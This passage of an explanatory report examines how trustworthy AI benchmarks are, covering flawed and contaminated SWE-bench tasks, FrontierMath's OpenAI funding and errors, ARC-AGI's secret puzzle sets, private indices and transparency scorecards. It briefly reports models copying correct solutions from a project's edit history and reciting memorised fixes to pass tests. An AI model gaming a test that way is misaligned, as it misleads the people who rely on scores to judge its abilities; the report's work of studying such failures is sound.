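| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |
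| August 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

Some of the improvement came from the software around the model. A language model needs an agent tool, also called a scaffold, to open files, run commands and try again after an error. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared there with nine different tools and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries were only 8.8 points apart. Readers could not simply subtract the tool's effect, because which of two tools did better could depend on the model.

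A better tool also helps customers, but a team can tune its tool to the twelve Python projects in the test. SWE-bench's maintainers run a separate ranking in which every model uses the same basic setup, which they say they don't adjust to raise scores.

Developers could also train their models on similar tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had released 19,000 of them, drawn from 37 other projects, and in 2025 the SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, a kit for training coding agents. Training on the same kind of task as the test probably improved the products as well as the scores, because fixing reported bugs is a large part of what customers want.

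Developers sometimes left out tasks that wouldn't run on their systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solves 350 tasks scores 70.0% out of 500 but 73.4% out of 477. That difference is larger than many of the leads companies advertised.

The leaderboard could no longer reliably rank its top entries. When Liu and colleagues retrieved it in July 2026, the top two had each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other hadn't. A fair comparison of two entries counts only the tasks that one solved and the other failed. For a typical pair of neighbours in the top thirty, there were about 61 such tasks, split roughly 31 to 30. The split would have to be about 39 to 22 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to that.

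### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the top score was rising slowly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models had reached their limits or the remaining tasks were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

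OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. In 49, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. In 26, they checked for features beyond those the issue described. The other seven had various faults. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for its model, and the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark.

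One of the flawed tasks came from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs, and a user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marked `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

Suppose a model solves this by writing a function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams come out exactly as the user wanted. The programmer who originally fixed the problem called the function `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. The hidden tests begin by importing `get_annotation`. Because the model's code has no function with that name, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams, and the grader records a failure.

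A model can pass this task by guessing the name or by having seen the original fix, so the flaw favors models that saw the fix in training. OpenAI also found evidence of this contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about each task, with GPT-5 changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a login problem after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix including its line numbers.

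These examples show that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it, because OpenAI published a few striking cases and no overall rate. A better sign that memory affected scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

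Liu and colleagues also looked for contamination by checking whether the age of a fix affected how often the top ten entries solved its task. Models might have memorised older fixes better because they have been online longer, but age had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence against contamination, because every fix in the benchmark was public by 2023 and a model trained in 2025 could have seen any of them.

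Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% supports OpenAI's suspicion. If it solved 475 of the 500 tasks, it must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. Fable may have guessed unusually well, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a rise from 81% to 95% on this test is poor evidence of how much better a model has become at programming.

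Anthropic continued to report Verified scores after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, adding a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems", as Ganhotra records. ImageNet's organisers could end their contest because they ran it. Anyone with a copy of a public benchmark can keep running it, so it falls out of use only when developers stop reporting scores and readers stop asking for them.

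### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro scores until better tests were available. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, had released the test in September 2025 to solve the problems of the earlier versions. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, so the tasks are harder than those in Verified.

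To guard against contamination, Scale AI published only 731 of the tasks and kept another 858 private, along with 276 from companies whose code it had bought. It also chose public projects with "copyleft" licences, hoping that developers would be wary of training on them because these licences require people who reuse the code to share their work on the same terms. In Scale AI's first tests, the best score was 43.6% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the companies' tasks.

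For SWE-bench Pro, people also rewrote the issues, listed the requirements that the tests enforced and named any function the tests would use. If pylint's diagram problem had been in Pro, the description should have included `get_annotation`.

Developers adopted Pro quickly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, added it to a public dashboard and reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). OpenAI reported that the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale AI's own paper reports 43.6%, so some of that rise probably came from better testing setups.

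The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already described an audit of 100 random tasks and begged readers not to switch. The audit found that many tests barely checked the behavior requested in the issue. One task involved an operator that should report whether a value is absent from a list. The original programmers had written both the operator and its test incorrectly, then corrected them later, but Scale AI had copied the faulty test. To pass it, a model's code had to wrongly report that the number 3 was in the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

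OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

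Some tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete work, so the flaws could raise or lower a score. The engineers considered only 482 of the public tasks sound. A model scoring 80.3% had passed 587, so at least 105 of its passes came from tasks they considered broken.

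### Did OpenAI drop Pro because it was losing?

OpenAI published the audit on July 8, 2026. The same day, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, which it promoted for coding, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Grok had just beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Pro, which led critics to accuse OpenAI of faulting a test it had trusted when it was winning.

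Handy AI's *Model Drop* puts Grok near 65%, four and a half points behind Claude Opus 4.8 but higher than GPT-5.5's 58.6%. OpenAI was already behind when it launched GPT-5.5 in April. BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks* reported at the time that Claude Opus 4.7 had 64.3%. Grok's result therefore changed little for OpenAI, and an audit in which five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks must have started well before Grok's launch.

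Apart from the LessWrong post, the data company Datacurve also reported in May that Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting its own rival test, so it had a reason to find fault. *TestJack* (2026), which had no rival test to promote, re-examined 751 solutions that had passed Pro's tests and rejected 29.2% of them.

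The flaws were therefore real whatever OpenAI's motive. The suspicion is more reasonable when applied to the timing of developers' searches for flaws. A company that trails on a test has more reason to audit it than one that leads, and OpenAI could choose when to publish. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that same week. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have published as quickly if GPT-5.5 had been in first place.

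Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had checked the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, also said that a complaint filed in the benchmark's code repository had gone unanswered. Scale AI holds the 858 private tasks, so only it can compare models' scores on those with their scores on the public tasks. If models that score 80% on the public tasks do much worse on the private ones, part of the public score came from contamination or from tuning to the public set.

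### What developers used next

OpenAI did not name a replacement in July, and by late 2026 the industry had not agreed on one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped Pro in mid-June because some models were copying the correct solution from a project's edit history. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's engineers wrote the benchmark's 113 tasks from scratch, so no earlier fix existed for a model to memorise. The graders check what the program does and should accept any function name.

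The switch changed the ranking, although the models themselves stayed the same. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool rose from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's coding index, passing Claude Opus 4.8 at 73, according to The Decoder. A company may gain more by influencing which test people use than by improving its model by a few points.

Writing new tasks doesn't guarantee that the graders are right. *TestJack* also checked passing solutions on three other benchmarks:

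| Benchmark | Passing solutions that the audit rejected |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 53.6% |

By this measure, the discarded Verified is the best of the four. The audit covered only solutions that had passed, so it would miss a task like pylint's, which rejects correct solutions. Longer tasks also give a solution more places to go wrong. Still, DeepSWE's high figure is a good reason not to assume that it fixes these problems.

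Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark intended to be closer to paid work. It uses private code licensed from companies, which models are very unlikely to have seen. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's agent tool, scored 38.8%. That is encouraging evidence that coding models rely on more than memory, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one or two unusual ones could change the ranking.

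Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a solution is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, judging design as well as correctness. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Cognition is not a third party, because it sells the coding agent Devin and tests its own model, SWE-2, on the benchmark. It did publish an unflattering result for SWE-2, whose score fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9% on this one, while Opus 5.5's fell by nine points.

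Developers also turned to tests that outsiders can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", with no scores for other companies' models. Keeping a test inside a company does not always prevent contamination. The coding company Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired, found that some of its own code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data and given the model an unfair advantage on Cursor's in-house benchmark. Cursor withdrew those scores, Handy AI reports. Some third parties, including the organisers of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, also keep their test questions secret.

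### The proposal for an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a rule for every coding leaderboard: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also publish:

- how people checked the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any hidden requirements that the tests enforce
- what they did to detect or prevent contamination, and how much doubt remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are better than others

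He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

The second score could change which model ranks first. If model A solves 400 of Pro's sound tasks and 150 of its broken ones, while model B solves 420 and 110, A leads on the full test by 550 to 530, but B solves more of the sound tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently use its audit to calculate this score, because the company published how many tasks were broken but not which ones. In 2024, by contrast, it released its reviewers' ratings of every task they examined.

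An audit trail would be expensive. OpenAI's engineers alone made more than 1,400 reviews of Pro, which a university group could not easily pay for. AI agents can do some of the work more cheaply, but OpenAI's agents found fewer broken tasks than its engineers did, particularly tasks with lenient tests. Publishing hidden requirements also helps developers prepare for the benchmark, although a test isn't worth protecting if it depends on keeping the name `get_annotation` hidden.

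The trail would also need to show whether the ranking reflects real differences in performance, because a benchmark with 500 perfect tasks can still fail to separate two good models. Liu and colleagues propose publishing groups of entries whose results don't clearly differ. Their method puts the top thirty entries on Verified into two or three groups, depending on the statistical correction. They also want each entry to name the model and tool that produced it, since only 61 of the 134 entries gave a single usable model name.

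Developers may still have little reason to cooperate. Reiter (2025), in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, observes that developers often ignore the better-designed leaderboards when announcing new models, perhaps because dubious ones make it easier to claim impressive results. The LessWrong audit was free to read from February, but developers kept advertising their Pro scores until the summer. Ganhotra's rule would put such information next to the score, where buyers would see it, but it has no penalty for companies that leave it out.

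## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: tests that keep their questions secret

Models could recite fixes from SWE-bench because the bugs and fixes had been on a public website for years. An organiser can prevent this by writing new questions and not publishing them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older solutions.

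Outsiders can't read a secret test's questions, look for mistakes or run the test again, as they can with MMLU. They have to trust that the questions are fair, the answers are right and no developer has seen them. FrontierMath, a secret mathematics test, turned out to have errors in 42% of its problems, and OpenAI had most of the solutions.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer. Mathematicians who wrote problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored over 25% on the benchmark. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

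Until then, Epoch had not said publicly that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the connection, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that his organisation had made a mistake. Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

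Besiroglu wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. But Epoch acknowledged that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told some of them and not others, so the contract only partly explains the lack of disclosure.

Epoch says it approached several possible funders before OpenAI. Tests like this are expensive. A reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate is probably too high because it assumed about 1,000 problems, roughly three times the real number.

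Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. It now states OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's web page. It also changed how it holds problems back. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, had objected that OpenAI would still see the questions in the 50-problem set. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. When Epoch added Tier 4, a set of harder problems, it kept 20 of them entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division as it stood before a revision in June 2026:

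| Part of the test | Problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

### Did OpenAI misuse its access?

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained models on the FrontierMath problems. It had agreed not to, but only verbally, according to Besiroglu. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check.

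A company can also benefit from a secret test without training on it. OpenAI could, for example, train ten small models with different methods, test them all on FrontierMath and keep the method that scores best. Other developers have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. The agreement Besiroglu described covered training and did not clearly rule out using the problems to compare methods, although OpenAI has denied using them to guide o3's development.

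The first o3 score made people more suspicious. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch published its own result for the released model on April 18, 2025, and it was only 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems, according to the news report *Nobody's Perfect*. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch 290. If the 290 include all of the 180, the selection can't explain the whole gap, because Epoch's 10% means the model solved about 29 problems, and even if all of them were among the 180, it would have scored only about 16% on that set.

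OpenAI had published two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's lead mathematician pointed this out in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, adding that the public couldn't get the higher performance from the model. Epoch's measurement is therefore close to OpenAI's lower figure. OpenAI misleadingly publicised a result from a setup that customers couldn't use, much as Meta did with Maverick on Arena, but this is not evidence that o3 had seen the answers.

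The problems that Epoch held back are a more direct check. If a model had learned OpenAI's copies of the solutions, it should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. The first row of this table comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the other rows come from the GPT-5.4 announcement.

| Model | Part of the test | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
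|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an older model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, five of them held out from OpenAI. On Tiers 1–3, the score was 10 points higher on the problems OpenAI had access to, which is suspicious, but with only 53 held-out problems, chance could easily produce that gap. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

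This is good evidence against large-scale memorisation in those models. It can't rule out a small advantage, because the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier. It also doesn't cover the version of o3 that OpenAI tested in December 2024. Epoch could improve the check by publishing the same split for Claude and Gemini models, whose developers had no access. If those models also scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would just mean that those problems are harder.

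### Errors that outsiders couldn't find

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Those errors had survived for up to a year and a half. A LessWrong reader could audit SWE-bench Pro in a few days because its tasks were public, but a mathematician who doubted FrontierMath's answers had almost nothing to examine. All scores rose on the corrected version and the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the errors had mainly understated every model's ability.

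| Model | Who reported the score | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | Original | Over 25% | – |
| o3, April 2025 | Epoch AI | Original | 10% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Epoch AI | Original | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI | Original | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Epoch AI | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, later in 2026 | OpenAI | Corrected | – | 97.6% |

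Progress was already quick before the correction. The best score on a single run was 29% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026 an Anthropic model led, even though OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems. OpenAI says the model "saturates" Tier 4.

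The answer to a secret question may still be in the mathematical literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Epoch's next mathematics test doesn't need a secret answer key because it uses questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

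Developers can't train a model on the solution to an open problem until someone solves it. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). All the models tested so far were trained on data collected before those solutions appeared. Later models' training data may include them, so Epoch will need to either drop the solved problems or report them separately.

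### ARC-AGI's three sets of questions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to pass from memory. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, each pair might show a shape and its mirror image. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test and divides the puzzles into three sets:

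- **Public:** anyone can download these puzzles and practise on them.
- **Semi-private:** ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models, which means sending them to the developers' servers.
- **Private:** these are for a prize contest, in which entries run on the contest's own computers without internet access.

The semi-private set is less secure because a developer could record the questions as they arrive. Truong and colleagues consider this the main difference between testing AI and testing people. A student may remember a few exam questions, but a company's server could store every question in full. Some developers offer customers a service that doesn't keep their data, but the test's owner has to trust that promise.

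The contest has stricter conditions. Winners must publish their code, and a limit on computing cost stops teams from winning just by spending more. According to ARC Prize (2025), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries that year, and the best scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Its score was about 1.6 times as high at eleven times the cost, though the comparison is rough because the two were tested on different sets of puzzles.

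Contestants have to use models they can run themselves. ARC Prize reports that one of the winning entries in a 2026 round used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The leading laboratories would have to publish their code to win, and keeping it secret is probably worth far more to them than the prize. The contest mainly influences independent researchers, while the separate ranking of commercial models influences the large companies.

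ARC Prize verifies the scores in that ranking by running each model on hidden puzzles itself instead of accepting the developer's figure. It announced a formal programme, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025. It also publishes the cost beside each score, so readers can see when a developer has used a lot of computing to gain a few extra points.

### Three versions in seven years

Models solved many of the puzzles even though the test questions were secret. In December 2024 a version of o3 scored more than 75% on the first ARC-AGI, which dated from 2019, and ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles the following March. When models started to improve on those, ARC Prize switched to small turn-based games for ARC-AGI-3. The games have no instructions, so the system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

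| Version | Released | Early scores | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | – | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% for the best verified commercial model by December 2025 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% for every leading model tested | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

People with no preparation had solved all 135 of ARC-AGI-3's games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scores are not simply percentages of games won, however. They also depend on the number of actions, and the formula squares the comparison with a person:

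efficiency = (actions the person needed / actions the AI needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level, not 10%. A model that eventually wins every game can score close to zero, so the first scores don't mean models failed more than 99% of the levels.

ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best human player. After people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, it noticed that an unlucky early choice in at least one level could put the best action count out of reach. Later results therefore use the median player as the baseline, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. This change raises scores. If the median player needs 15 actions in the example above, the model's score rises from 1% to 2.25%, which is much too small an increase to explain the jump to Astra's scores. Having some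 public games was also useful because players found a fault that ARC Prize's own testing had missed.

Astra's two scores come from different agent tools, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. That run cost $26,000. With a harness that preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9% for $19,000. R&D World reports that Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person in the second run.

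OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement. In a footnote, the company says that it used its own setup to better match real-world performance and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Using its own setup is reasonable if customers get the same one. But the announcement's table lists 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with no sign that Opus 5 had equivalent help. If Opus 5 used the standard tool, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, still about twice as high. Keeping the questions secret can't settle this kind of dispute, because it is about how to run the test.

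The launch announcement also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called Astra the best model his organisation had ever tested. Both may well be right, but their organisations need developers to care about their tests, so they benefit from appearing in a product launch, as Arena does.

### How far secrecy has spread

Artificial Analysis, the firm that replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding ranking, also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Version 5, from October 2026, uses nine. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* marks five of them as private:

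| Test | What it covers | Weight in the index | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | No |
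| CritPt v2 | Hard science problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | No |

Private tests carry 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Outsiders can repeat only the other 40%, so someone who gets a different total can't tell where the difference comes from. One private test, FrontierCode, belongs to Cognition, which competes on it with its own model, so a competitor controls a quarter of the private weight. Artificial Analysis does publish its weights and scoring methods, so a reader who distrusts one test can recalculate the ranking without it if the separate scores are available.

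The choice of tests matters as much as their secrecy. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra led easily on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 but scored 61.2 on an earlier version of the index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

### A simulation of private and public tests

Dave and colleagues built a simulation to explore what might happen if secret benchmarks replaced public ones. It has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of consumers, and it runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month.

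Each developer's system has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark is a set of weights on those areas, and its score is the weighted average of the abilities plus noise. Consumers have their own weights, which determine how satisfied they are. The researchers subtract satisfaction from the score, so a positive difference means the score overstates what users get.

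Developers can't see a benchmark's exact weights, but they learn about the weights from their scores and then divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Some runs use fixed rules for decisions, and in others a language model plays the companies, funders and regulator. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, so a developer that follows its scores will build something slightly different from what consumers want.

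Dave and colleagues then varied whether the evaluator publishes or withholds a benchmark's questions and weights. Withholding them narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a system scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for communication. If its users care equally about the two, their satisfaction is 65.

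| Version of the test | Weight on reasoning | Weight on communication | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 20% | 74 | 9 |
| Private, closer to users' needs | 60% | 40% | 68 | 3 |
| Private, further from users' needs | 95% | 5% | 78.5 | 13.5 |

The third test is completely secret and gives users the worst information. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune models to a test, but it doesn't make the test measure the right things.

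The simulation is weak evidence about real markets. The researchers set the consumers' weights by hand, and the gap depends partly on the mismatch they assumed between benchmarks and consumers. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. Akhtar and colleagues studied real benchmarks, but too few of them were private to settle the question.

### Private questions with a public design

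Truong and colleagues propose keeping secret a test's questions and answers, and the rules for marking and combining them. They would publish the test's design, which is an account of what the test is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does.

Their main model is the SAT, the American college admission exam. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition tests are another example. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs all of it on the same hidden images and publishes the results. Truong and colleagues criticise Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards for hiding both the questions and much of the design.

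They also use economic theory to explain why some secrecy helps. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between mathematics and writing, and each unit adds a point in that subject. If it knows that the test is 90% mathematics, it will put everything into mathematics and score 90. If the evaluator instead secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the test is 90% mathematics or 90% writing, putting everything into mathematics scores either 90 or 10, while an even split always scores 50. The average is the same, but a developer that dislikes risk will choose the split, and users will get a more balanced product. This works only if the developer is cautious, and a company that needs first place to attract investors might prefer to gamble.

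Making the benchmark's design public would have helped with part of the FrontierMath controversy. Truong and colleagues want evaluators to disclose who defines a benchmark and how they choose its contents, including any sponsor that competes on it. But they would keep the marking rules secret as well as the questions, which goes too far. The confusion over o3 and Astra came from unclear or inconsistent test conditions, and evaluators can publish test conditions without revealing any questions.

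The proposal also wouldn't have exposed FrontierMath's faulty problems, because the faults were in the content. Finding such faults requires either an outside auditor who agrees to keep the questions secret or the release of old questions once they are no longer useful. The best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath, so publishing it would do little harm and would let mathematicians check the rest. But under the terms disclosed in 2025, Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to release the original 300 problems.

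## Scorecards for safety and transparency

Customers want capable models, so developers can advertise high scores on FrontierMath or Arena. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker protects employees who report dangers or publishes how much electricity it used in training. Several groups nevertheless publish scorecards that grade a company's conduct or disclosure rather than its model's performance. They hope companies will compete for good grades as they compete for places on Arena.

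Two scorecards, one led from Stanford University and one from the Future of Life Institute, have run long enough to show whether companies responded. Companies published new information for both, but much of it was easy for them to provide, and some companies later stopped publishing it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies build other products on. The Stanford-led researchers launched their index in October 2023, hoping to encourage developers to share more about these models, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). It has 100 indicators, which work like yes-or-no questions about each company's main model. A company gets one point for each question it answers publicly in enough detail. The indicators cover three areas:

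- **Upstream:** what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of the people who prepared the data.
- **Model:** the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and whether outsiders tested it.
- **Downstream:** release and use, for example how the company enforces its rules for users.

Companies earn the points for disclosing their practices, regardless of how good those practices are. A company that reported paying data workers $2 an hour would get the same point as one that reported paying $40.

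| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 | 41 | 95 |

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators for the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and 14 agreed. The researchers scored the reports, sent the scores back and spent several weeks discussing them with the companies, which could add information to earn more points.

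On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. For the first time, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. AI21 Labs also published its first model card for Jurassic-2, describing what the model can do and where it falls short. Six companies gave new information about how much computing power they had used.

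The new information that companies disclosed for the index is the best evidence that a scorecard has changed what AI companies do. It appeared in reports written for the index or in documents that companies updated in response to it, so they probably would not have published it at that time otherwise. The new information raised the average score by 14.2 points, to 58 from the roughly 44 it would have been without it.

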